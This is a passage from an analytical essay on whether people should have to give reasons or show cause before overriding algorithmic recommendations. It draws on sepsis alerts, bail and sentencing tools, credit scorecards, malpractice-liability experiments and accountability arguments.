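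Dekarske and colleagues (2015) found that clinicians chose more fitting reasons for overriding an alert when they picked from a list written for that particular alert rather than a general list used for all alerts. This makes the record more accurate, but it doesn't show that the overrides themselves were better.

### Written reasons for bail

Smith proposes that judges give written reasons whenever they set bail or impose conditions on a defendant's release, but not when they release someone on a simple promise to return. The requirement would apply even in courts that use no risk assessment. Where a court has a tool that recommends release, judges would have to give written reasons for decisions harsher than the recommendation.

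Smith intends release to be the easier choice, and expects busy courts to release more people to avoid the writing. That would reduce detentions, but it would not by itself make judges better at deciding whom to detain. Smith also argues that writing makes judges consider factors they would otherwise skip, and accepts that some may discover dangers they had overlooked and become stricter.

One argument for the proposal is that some courts give little thought to bail. In Harris County, Texas, hearing officers used to deal with as many as 45 people in a session, for a minute or two each. They set bail by a schedule based on the charge and lowered the amount in only 7 percent of cases in 2015. A judge reviewed the amounts a day later and changed them in fewer than 1 percent of misdemeanor cases.

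Illinois provides the most encouraging evidence. It abolished cash bail in 2023, and its judges must now explain in writing why they are detaining someone and why milder conditions would not work. The median hearing grew from four minutes to 16, and judges began to give more specific explanations. But the law also changed who could be detained and how hearings worked, so requiring written reasons may have contributed little to these changes. More specific explanations also do not show that judges detained the right people. Jail populations fell by less than reformers had hoped.

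Smith would add several safeguards to prevent stock reasons like Kentucky's "flight risk." Judges would have to cite facts about the individual defendant. A second judge would promptly review the decision and could be limited to the reasons in the original document, in which case the defendant would be released if the first judge had written only a stock phrase. Release would be automatic if the judge did not give reasons by a deadline, such as 48 hours. Officials would also audit the rulings for repeated wording.

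Judges may ignore a duty to give reasons if breaching it has no consequences. North Carolina's appeal court has treated a failure to give reasons for a bail decision as a "technical statutory violation" that does not help a defendant unless it harmed his case. Federal judges must record certain findings in securities lawsuits, and a study that Smith cites found that they did so in about 13.5 percent of cases.

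The main objection to requiring written reasons is the time they take. A federal appeals court rejected the requirement for Harris County because hearing officers would have had to write 50,000 opinions a year. At ten minutes each, these would take about 8,300 hours, the working time of four or five full-time officers. A large county could afford this, but each case would take several times as long as it did when hearings lasted a minute or two. Smith thinks the burden might usefully force prosecutors to bring fewer cases. It might also lead officers to paste the same paragraph into every opinion.

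Spending longer on each reason doesn't help if nobody who can judge it will read it. In a model where giving reasons only adds effort, the extra effort improves the choice of overrides only when people are surest of the ones they get right. A reader with the power to act can do more, if the reason contains something to check. A pharmacist can look up whether a doctor ordered the blood test she promised, and a reviewing judge can ask which missed court dates made a defendant a flight risk. Neither could check a reason that just said "clinical judgment" or "danger". The reader's interests also matter, because a judge who writes for voters has more reason to fear releasing the wrong person than detaining the wrong person.

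## Who is accountable when overriding is restricted?

Being accountable for a decision can mean having to answer for it, being legally liable for the harm it causes, or having the power to correct it. When one person decides freely, all three usually apply to that person. A rule that restricts overriding can divide them among several people.

Suppose a sepsis protocol calls for a large dose of fluid for a patient on dialysis, as one did for Adam Hart's patient in Nevada, but no doctor is nearby to step in. The nurse asks her supervisor for permission not to follow the protocol, the supervisor refuses, and the fluid leaves the patient needing a ventilator.

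At the hospital's inquiry, the nurse has to answer for the dose of fluid because she gave it. She can say that she objected, but the chart may record only the alert and the dose. The supervisor can cite the protocol. The committee that wrote it can reply that nurses were free to ask for an exception, so nobody has to explain why the protocol did not account for dialysis.

If the patient sues, the nurse can't rely entirely on her instructions, because she owes the patient competent care whatever the software recommends. The hospital would normally be liable for her negligence and the supervisor's, since it employs both. The software vendor's contract may leave the final decision to clinicians.

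Only the supervisor or a doctor could have corrected this patient's treatment, and only the committee or the vendor can protect future dialysis patients. The approval rule took away the nurse's power to correct the mistake but left her accountable for it and at risk of a lawsuit. The hospital could partly fix this by logging refused requests as well as granted ones, so that the supervisor's decision is on record.

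### Why agreeing is safer than departing

A reasons requirement usually applies only to departures. Someone who follows the algorithm explains nothing, which makes her mistakes harder to find.

Suppose two nurses each receive 100 alerts, ten of which are false and call for treatment that would harm the patient. One nurse follows every alert. The other rejects 12, nine of them correctly.

| | Follows every alert | Rejects 12 alerts |
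|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed by following a false alert | 10 | 1 |
| Patients harmed by rejecting a true alert | 0 | 3 |
| Override forms on file | 0 | 12 |
| Override forms linked to a harmed patient | 0 | 3 |

Suppose one nurse makes ten mistakes by following an algorithm's recommendations, and another makes three serious mistakes by overriding them. The first nurse's patients do much worse, but a manager who reviews override forms will find only the second nurse's mistakes. The first nurse's mistakes are in the charts, but each looks like a case in which a patient received the recommended treatment and deteriorated anyway. Nurses who care about their own records therefore have a reason to follow the recommendations, even when their patients do worse as a result.

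People who comply with an algorithm's wrong decision may not notice the mistake. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was, and then judged the drug more effective for them. A wrong classification could therefore make a physician more confident in the system.

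One remedy is to ask people who agree with the algorithm to give reasons. Wisconsin does this by requiring judges who use COMPAS to explain what else supports a sentence. The added work depends on how often people agree. Federal probation officers override about 9 of every 100 risk assessments, so requiring them to explain every agreement would add about 91 explanations. Sampling one agreement in ten would add only about nine, but officers would still have to explain every override, with only a 10 percent chance of having to explain an agreement.

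Sampling departures at the same rate would remove the difference. It would take about ten explanations per 100 assessments, roughly as many as a rule requiring them for every departure but no other decisions. But the agency would lose nine-tenths of its officers' reasons for departing, the explanations most likely to reveal a flaw in the tool.

Reasons for agreeing can also be empty, since an officer can always write "I agree with the score." Sampled officers could instead record their own judgment before they see the score. An officer who rated someone low risk and then accepted a high score would have a specific change to explain, and the agency could check whether such changes improved decisions.

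### How mock jurors judge physicians

Experiments suggest that jurors also treat agreement with a computer as safer. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

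Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
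|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Legal scholars had expected doctors to protect themselves by giving standard care whatever the computer recommended. In the 2020 experiment, a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose scored about half a point lower than one who followed the advice. The later study found no meaningful difference between those two choices in any group, but in every group a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose fared worse than one who followed it.

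In the 2020 ratings, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 1.22 points lower if the AI had advised against it, and doctors who gave the nonstandard dose faced the same penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Giving the nonstandard dose itself lowered scores by only 0.68 points, so participants minded doctors rejecting the AI's advice more than they minded nonstandard treatment. Among American adults in 2023, the penalty for disagreeing was only 0.42 points. Attitudes may have changed, but the researchers also recruited people through a different company.

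Radiologists face a similar penalty. In a 2025 experiment, more than 1,300 people judged a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found the bleed, 72.9 percent sided with the patient, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). In a second case, about a missed lung cancer that the AI had found, 78.7 percent did.

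On these figures, a doctor can face more legal risk for making the better medical decision. Suppose she thinks that following the advice would harm 10 in 100 such patients, while overriding it would harm 8. If 50 percent of harmed patients win their claims when she followed the advice and 73 percent win when she overrode it, following leads to 5 successful claims and overriding to nearly 6. Overriding is legally safer only if it cuts the chance of harm by about a third. This calculation simplifies by treating the share of jurors as the chance of losing a case, but if doctors are more likely to lose after overriding, some good overrides will be legally riskier than following the advice.

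Telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes reduces the radiologist's risk of being found liable. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, compared with a third when they were told how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result, as well as after, also helps protect the radiologist. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports another experiment with the same brain bleed, which the AI again flagged and the radiologist again missed. When the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) found against the radiologist. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand, 74 of 140 (53 percent) did. A second reading takes time, however. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says of the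 radiologist's position in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

Participants in all these experiments read short scenarios. They didn't hear from rival experts or deliberate as a group, as jurors in a real trial would. The doctors in the scenarios were also free to override the advice they received. If a supervisor refused to let a nurse depart from bad advice, jurors might forgive her for following it. They might also see an approval rule as proof that the hospital considered departures dangerous, and judge a nurse more harshly for breaking it.

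Doctors may misjudge which choice protects them from liability. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) reports interviews with ten physicians about a hypothetical system that recommends drug doses. Most said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because of the liability it might create. If real jurors resemble mock jurors, disregarding it would increase their risk of liability.

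### What courts have decided

Courts have decided few relevant cases. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 cases and found 51 decisions worth studying that involved physical injuries and AI or other software, including some outside medicine. In *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the law firm Hogan Lovells also finds little case law on how to divide liability when an AI tool contributes to an injury.

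The case closest to the nurse's is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Supreme Court of Alabama decided in 2023. A heart-screening program classified Joshua Sampson, a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects, as "normal", and he died weeks later. According to Mello and Guha, the claim against the physicians could go to trial, on the theory that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. The negligence claim against the developer failed, partly because its license left final decisions to physicians.

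*Sampson* suggests that a physician who follows wrong advice has no complete defense, even if jurors judge her less harshly than one who rejects good advice. It also gives developers a reason to insist that clinicians are in charge. Hogan Lovells advises companies that they may reduce legal risk by making clear in marketing and training that AI tools do not replace independent medical judgment.

But a hospital can buy a tool under such a license and then forbid its nurses to reject the tool's advice without approval. The license would then describe a freedom the nurses don't have. An injured patient could argue that the hospital took over responsibility when it made the advice binding, although *Sampson* did not involve such a rule.

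In a November 2026 policy, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, calls on legislatures to make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require clinicians to use a particular AI product (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The AMA has an interest in moving liability away from doctors, but its principle is sound where overrides are restricted, because whoever removes a clinician's choice can better prevent the resulting errors than the clinician can. The policy is less convincing where it would also shield physicians who were free to reject the advice and had good reason to.

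Hospitals can settle some of this by contract. Mello and Guha suggest that developers agree to pay for errors in a model's output, and hospitals for errors that result from poor deployment. Under that division, the hospital should pay if its approval rule stopped a nurse from correcting an error she had noticed. But the contract doesn't protect the nurse from a lawsuit. The liability clause in California's vetoed AB 2575 would have given her some help.

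### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people tend to blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted. News reports blamed human error, although the plant's design had misled the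 operators and its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident much worse by overriding an automatic safety system that was working, so someone could reasonably cite the case in favor of restricting overrides. Elish's argument better fits the nurse, who understood the danger and lacked only the authority to act on it.

In experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), when a team's decision turned out badly, people held a human member more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human.

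Operators may feel less responsible when their choices are restricted. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and the last emergency always ended in a crash. People with one action felt less responsible than the rest, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. An institution could therefore keep its staff feeling responsible by leaving them a token choice, which Faas and colleagues warn against.

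Green argues that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors, so a policy that relies on them to do so creates a false sense of security. He argues that such a policy also makes the vendors who sell the algorithm and the policymakers who adopt it less accountable. An agency can answer complaints about a harmful system by saying that an official reviewed every case, even if the official had a minute for each and needed a signature to override the algorithm.

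Defenders of oversight can reply that recording overrides makes both the official and the algorithm easier to audit. When an official overrides the algorithm, the institution has two judgments of the same case and can compare them with what happened later. A hospital that reads the charts behind 500 rejected alerts can learn which nurses misjudge patients and where the model's predictions are wrong.

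Records of overrides can provide evidence about a model's mistakes, but they are incomplete. They omit overrides that a supervisor refused, unless the hospital logs refusals, and overrides that a nurse never requested because she expected a refusal. Stricter limits therefore leave less evidence about the model's mistakes. If nobody studies the records, the institution gains only a file of its employees' signatures to produce when something goes wrong.

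### What institutions do with override records

An institution can use override records to correct its model, to detect discrimination or to discipline staff. Physicians seem to welcome the first use. Two of the ten physicians Mansi and Riedl interviewed asked how to document the system's failures so that someone could fix them.

To detect discrimination, an institution also needs records of the cases in which staff followed the algorithm. Suppose a bank's analysts approve 40 white applicants and 10 Black applicants below the cut-off. If 400 white applicants and 100 Black applicants scored that low, the analysts made exceptions for 10 percent of each group. If 400 applicants from each group scored that low, white applicants were four times as likely to get an exception. This comparison covers only the exceptions. If the score itself is unfair to Black applicants, most of the harm is in refusals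 that no analyst questioned.

Using the same records for discipline can make them less reliable for both purposes. In the earlier example, nurses rejected 200 sepsis alerts in a quarter, 120 of them because of leukemia. Suppose managers then warn the nurses with the most rejections, who are mainly cancer nurses because the model fails most often on their patients. The next quarter has 90 rejections, only 20 of them for leukemia. The model seems to have improved only because the nurses have started treating leukemia patients for infections they don't have.

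The threat of discipline also changes the reasons people record. A loan officer who approves white applicants on a hunch might write "seemed reliable" if the bank uses the form only to improve its scorecard, but if the bank could fire him over what he writes, he will look for something in the file that sounds better, such as savings. The bank then loses the candid entry that could have exposed the bias, and its developers may give savings too much weight.

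A hospital still has to deal with nurses who keep dismissing true alerts. It can find them by reviewing a sample of patients who deteriorated, whether or not anyone overrode the software, instead of relying on override forms. That review would also find a nurse who followed ten false alerts and never filled in a form. The people who maintain the model could then use override records without names, much as the proposed Right to Override Act would require.

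Removing names from those records doesn't remove them from patients' charts, and a court could still order the hospital to hand over the originals, as one ordered UnitedHealth to do with its staff evaluations. One physician in Mansi and Riedl's interviews anticipated that if the record said the physician had rejected the AI's advice because it didn't match the guidelines, a lawyer might ask which guidelines those were and how well the physician knew them.

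## Should the person who overrides have to show cause?

A court or hospital might accept some confusion about who is accountable as the price of better decisions. Making people show cause before they override an algorithm would be worth that price if the following argument were sound:

1. The algorithm predicts better, on average, than the people who use it.
2. Letting them override it freely makes the results worse.
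3. A cause requirement stops more bad overrides than good ones.
4. The decision should turn on what the algorithm predicts.
5. Anyone harmed by the result can still contest it.

People should therefore have to accept the algorithm's output unless they can show cause.

If most of a reviewer's overrides are wrong, a requirement that deters good and bad ones equally will still stop more bad ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer made 90 wrong overrides and 60 right ones. Deterring a third of each would stop 30 wrong overrides and 20 right ones. So if mistakes in each direction are equally harmful, a defender of the requirement only has to show that overriding without showing cause does more harm than good.

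But the same reasoning can justify banning overrides altogether, because the reviewer would still make 60 wrong overrides and 40 right ones. A cause requirement is better than a ban only if most of the overrides that meet it are correct.

### What advocates of algorithms propose

The legal scholars who argue hardest for algorithms propose something slightly different from requiring cause for an override. Woods's *Robophobia* argues that people expect perfection from machines while forgiving worse mistakes by humans. Woods would reverse the current default, under which a human does a job until someone makes the case for a machine. A motor vehicle department might license robot drivers automatically and make human drivers request a nonstandard license. Courts might set bail by algorithm unless there was a compelling due process argument against it.

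Woods's default determines whether a person or a machine does a job. A county that had justified using human bail judges would have met the burden once, and its judges would not have to give another reason each time they departed from a score. Woods also worries about having people supervise machines, because they may trust a machine when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. In some settings, full automation may be safest, an unaided human next and the combination worst. This is an argument for removing the person, so it counts against allowing overrides with cause as well as allowing them freely.

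*Automation Rights* (Lobel 2024) proposes a legal right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people, and would sometimes prohibit human intervention. One of Lobel's models is aviation, where planes may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Lobel would compare people and machines on more than accuracy, including how easily others can understand their decisions, trace their failures and improve them. Lobel counts criminal justice among the fields where AI has already proved better, but a tool as weak as Virginia's sentencing instrument would probably do poorly in that comparison.

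Sunstein and Gaffe suggest reducing algorithm aversion by showing people how well an algorithm performs, explaining why it works, and making it easy to use or making it the default. They do not propose a duty to obey the algorithm or to justify rejecting it. They also think aversion can be reasonable when people have local knowledge or care about more than accuracy. In one study they describe, corporate IT staff rejected an algorithm's advice because they foresaw problems elsewhere in the company's systems.

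The closest match to a requirement to show cause comes from medical ethics. Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor should align her judgment with a superior AI system's, though her practical know-how might excuse a departure. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, read this as putting the burden of proof on the doctor. Bjerring and Busch were themselves uneasy, because they thought a doctor who deferred in this way would violate central principles of patient-centered medicine.

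### When the average hides a local failure

Rejecting a better predictor can lead to worse results. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a highly effective machine learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgment under pressure from residents, and its success rate fell sharply.

But an algorithm that is more accurate than officials on average can be less accurate in a particular place. Suppose an algorithm is right in 85 percent of cases across ten counties with equal caseloads, and officials are right in 80 percent in every county. The algorithm could be right in 87 percent of cases in nine counties and only 67 percent in the tenth. A statewide rule requiring officials to show cause for overrides would then push those in the tenth county to follow an algorithm that is less accurate than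 they are.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes four ways a model can fail particular people. Its training data may include too few people like them, the model may be too simple, conditions may have changed since the data was collected, or the data may omit a relevant fact. Officials can often spot a missing fact about someone, but they may find it harder to cite changed conditions as cause. If a town's main factory is about to close, a credit scorecard may still give its workers points for their many years there. A loan officer may know about the closure but be unable to enter it on a form meant for what is unusual about the applicant, because it affects everyone at the factory.

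Defenders can reply that the bank should test its scorecard locally and suspend the cause requirement where the scorecard fails. That works only if someone runs the test before losses build up. Woods adds that machines' rapid improvement should count in their favor. Woods sees a case for allowing self-driving cars even if they were 20 percent worse than human drivers, provided wide use would soon make them much better. But many of the tools officials have to follow are points tables, which don't improve until someone revises them. Later improvements also don't help a defendant whom a poor tool has already kept in jail.

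### When everyone makes the same mistake

An algorithm can make fewer mistakes than human decision-makers and still shut more people out completely. Cen and Raghavan point out that a popular hiring algorithm may underrate the same applicant at every company, whereas human employers make more varied mistakes.

Suppose creditworthy borrowers each apply to three lenders. If the analysts at each lender wrongly refuse 20 percent of them, and their mistakes are independent, fewer than 1 percent would be refused by all three. If the lenders all follow the same score, and it wrongly rejects 10 percent, that 10 percent can't get a loan from any of them, which is more than ten times as many people even though the score's error rate is half the analysts'.

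The real gap would be smaller, because analysts may share training and prejudices. A mistake in a shared score is also easier to correct. But until someone corrects it, requiring cause for overrides at all three lenders removes much of the benefit of applying to more than one, because the borrower gets the same answer from each if none of them recognises her reason as cause.

### Losing skill and losing disagreements

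The effect of letting people override freely depends on the field. Most bail judges in one large city got worse results by doing so, but companies that extended credit to little-known firms did not. There is less evidence on whether requiring people to show cause would stop the harmful overrides rather than the useful ones, because the trials that required reasons used fixed rules instead of a model's predictions.

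*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. Overconfident people will sincerely believe they have cause to override, so a cause requirement is more likely to stop their bad overrides if they have to cite a fact that someone else can check.

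A cause requirement may also make people worse at overriding. A nurse who has followed a sepsis model for five years may no longer notice when a patient doesn't fit it. Woods answers a similar worry about autopilots by noting that flying became far safer overall, even though autopilots made some pilots complacent and may have contributed to major crashes. But autopilots operate mostly without help, whereas a cause requirement depends on the nurse's ability to spot exceptions, which following the model may weaken.

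Stopping overrides can also hide a model's decline. Suppose a hospital changes its laboratory equipment and false sepsis alerts rise from 10 to 30 a month. Nurses recognise two-thirds of the false alerts. If they can reject alerts freely, their correct rejections rise from about 7 to 20 a month, and someone will probably ask why. If they must cite a documented fact, such as dialysis, and only a fifth of the false alerts involve such a fact, correct rejections rise from 2 to 6, which a busy manager could miss.

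The hospital could let nurses record a disagreement while still following the alert, which would preserve the evidence about the model. However, a nurse who writes that a treatment is wrong and then gives it creates evidence against herself.

A disagreement can also improve the decision at hand. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding and kidney disease. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. After considering this advice, the doctor might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed. If doctors had to show cause for overrides, she would have to justify this compromise as an override, even though the system's advice led her to it.

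The requirement also lets people agree with an algorithm without giving a reason. Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that this is a mistake, because a doctor and an AI system can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons and both be wrong. They think the doctor has as much to justify when she agrees as when she disagrees. In an interview study, *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, cardiologists said they would rely on a system if it confirmed what they already thought.

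Jongsma and Sand were responding to a proposal by Kempt and Nagel that a second doctor should review a case whenever the first doctor and the AI disagree. If agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, the second doctor would also have to review the cases where they agree. Jongsma and Sand accept that this would use up the time hospitals hope to save with AI, and see it as a possible reason to reject the proposal.

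### A new job, a plea for mercy and a refusal

Better predictions lead to better decisions only if the decision should depend on what the algorithm predicts. Woods makes a similar point about a self-driving car that is very safe but travels at five miles an hour. People who call a machine better have to say what they want it to achieve, and Woods thinks an algorithm is the wrong choice if they aren't willing to say.

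A borrower might score 630, below a lender's cut-off of 650, because she started her job two months ago, even though she left an employer of eight years for a permanent post with higher pay. The lender mainly wants to know whether she will repay, which is what the score predicts. The loan officer objects that the scorecard treats every new job alike, and he can support his objection with her contract. Requiring him to show cause suits this decision well, although a community lender that helps people rebuild their credit might accept the forecast and lend to her anyway.

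Mercy is hard to fit into a rule that requires judges to show cause for an override. Suppose a risk assessment instrument rates a woman with many theft convictions as likely to steal again. The judge agrees, but wants to give her probation because she is caring for a dying parent. If the only permitted cause is an error in the forecast, the judge can't override the instrument for that reason.

Legislators could add hardship to the list of permitted grounds. A narrow definition would exclude some people who deserve mercy, while a broad one would let judges justify almost any lenient sentence. Defenders of a strict rule have reason to worry about that much freedom, because Virginia's judges gave young offenders shorter sentences but Black defendants longer ones at the same risk score.

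Punishment also depends on what a person has already done, and Huq explains why statistics are poor evidence of that. If a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time, a passerby who sees a blue screen and an owner who is out of the room and knows only the odds can both reasonably believe that it is blue. But only the passerby's evidence depends on the screen's actual color.

If courts punished people because of such odds, good behavior would not protect anyone from punishment, so the threat of punishment would not deter crime. Huq sees no similar objection to using statistics to make predictions, including in bail and parole decisions. A defendant's chance of missing court can therefore count for much more in a bail decision than in a sentence.

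Finally, suppose the patient with the lung clot refuses blood thinners. If she is competent to decide, her doctor needs no other reason to withhold them. She may accept the system's forecast and still refuse. Say treatment would prevent serious harm from the clot in 3 of every 100 such patients but cause serious bleeding in 2. A system that counts these harms equally will recommend treatment. But if she has bled before and thinks bleeding is twice as bad as the harm from a clot, she has good reason to refuse.

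The hospital should not count the patient's refusal as the doctor's override. If it did, a doctor with a high override rate would have a reason to pressure patients into accepting treatment. Woods's position would allow the refusal, because it lets people make choices whose harms fall mainly on themselves.

### Who should have to prove an exception?

The right to contest a result will miss some of the mistakes that a cause requirement stops officials from correcting, although defenders of the requirement expect it to catch them. People contest only the results that hurt them, and only if they can. A defendant whom a tool wrongly rates low risk has no reason to complain, and a patient on a ventilator is unable to.

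Huq repeats the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a single mistake doesn't prove the system was flawed, and that reviewing cases one by one may create more errors than it fixes. This is a good argument against requiring a person to review every decision, but a weaker one for stopping someone who has already found a mistake from correcting it.

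Cen and Raghavan would put the burden on the decision-maker. If a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception to the model, and inflict the harm only when sufficiently confident that the person is not. Low-stakes decisions would need only a brief check. They cite *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required "consideration of the character and record of the individual offender". Under their approach, a bail judge would have to show cause for following a recommendation to detain.

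Their claim rests partly on a conception of dignity that requires respect for what is particular about each person, and it does not assume that officials predict better than models. Huq answers that people generalise too, that governments require seat belts and vaccines because of statistics about whole populations, and that designers can give a model plenty of information about an individual. These are good reasons to doubt that only a human can treat someone as an individual, but they don't justify making an official ignore something particular about a person because it isn't on a list of permitted grounds.

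Presuming that everyone is an exception has problems too. It gives the doctor no guidance about the patient with the clot, because either choice could seriously harm her. In bail cases it protects defendants but puts anyone they might hurt at greater risk.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the model should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry standards of performance. Huq leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would add. A borrower could use such a right to challenge the scorecard, and if she won, correcting it would help everyone it had scored wrongly.

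Such a right would deal with local failures and shared mistakes better than an override rule, because it would give institutions a reason to look for them. It would do little for someone whose decisive fact is too rare for a model to learn from, and it would not guarantee a useful model. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly than Huq, to mean that predicted risks match actual rates. If 30 percent of offenders reoffend, a tool that gives every offender a 30 percent risk is perfectly calibrated, but a judge would have no reason to defer to it because it can't distinguish one offender from another.

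Green would also require a public agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to explain why the algorithm was appropriate and give evidence that it improved officials' decisions and that any planned human oversight worked. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. An agency that wanted officials to show cause for overrides would presumably need evidence that this requirement improved their decisions.

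### How better AI changes the argument

More accurate systems strengthen the case for a cause requirement. By the earlier break-even arithmetic, for overrides to improve on a model that is right 99 percent of the time, whatever prompts them must be more than 99 times as common among its mistakes as among its correct answers. Better systems can also use information that officials once had to supply. A language model, unlike a points table, can read a borrower's new contract and ask her why she changed jobs.

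However, the loss of skill may get worse. People get little practice in catching errors when a model errs only once in 100 cases, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot or explain. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Shared mistakes would affect fewer people, but if every lender used the same model, the people it wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to apply.

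The arguments about mercy, a patient's refusal and accountability do not depend on how accurate the system is. In 2020 Huq saw no reason to think machine learning could make moral decisions effectively in the foreseeable future. That technical objection is weaker now that a language model can write a reasoned case for or against mercy, but writing a good case does not give the model authority to decide. A legislature could grant that authority, much as the Australian legislature has let computer programs make some benefit decisions, but it would need a reason besides the accuracy of the system's forecasts.

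A future system might base its recommendation partly on how bad the patient with the clot thinks bleeding would be. Her doctor would then have less reason to override the recommendation, but the patient could still refuse the treatment.
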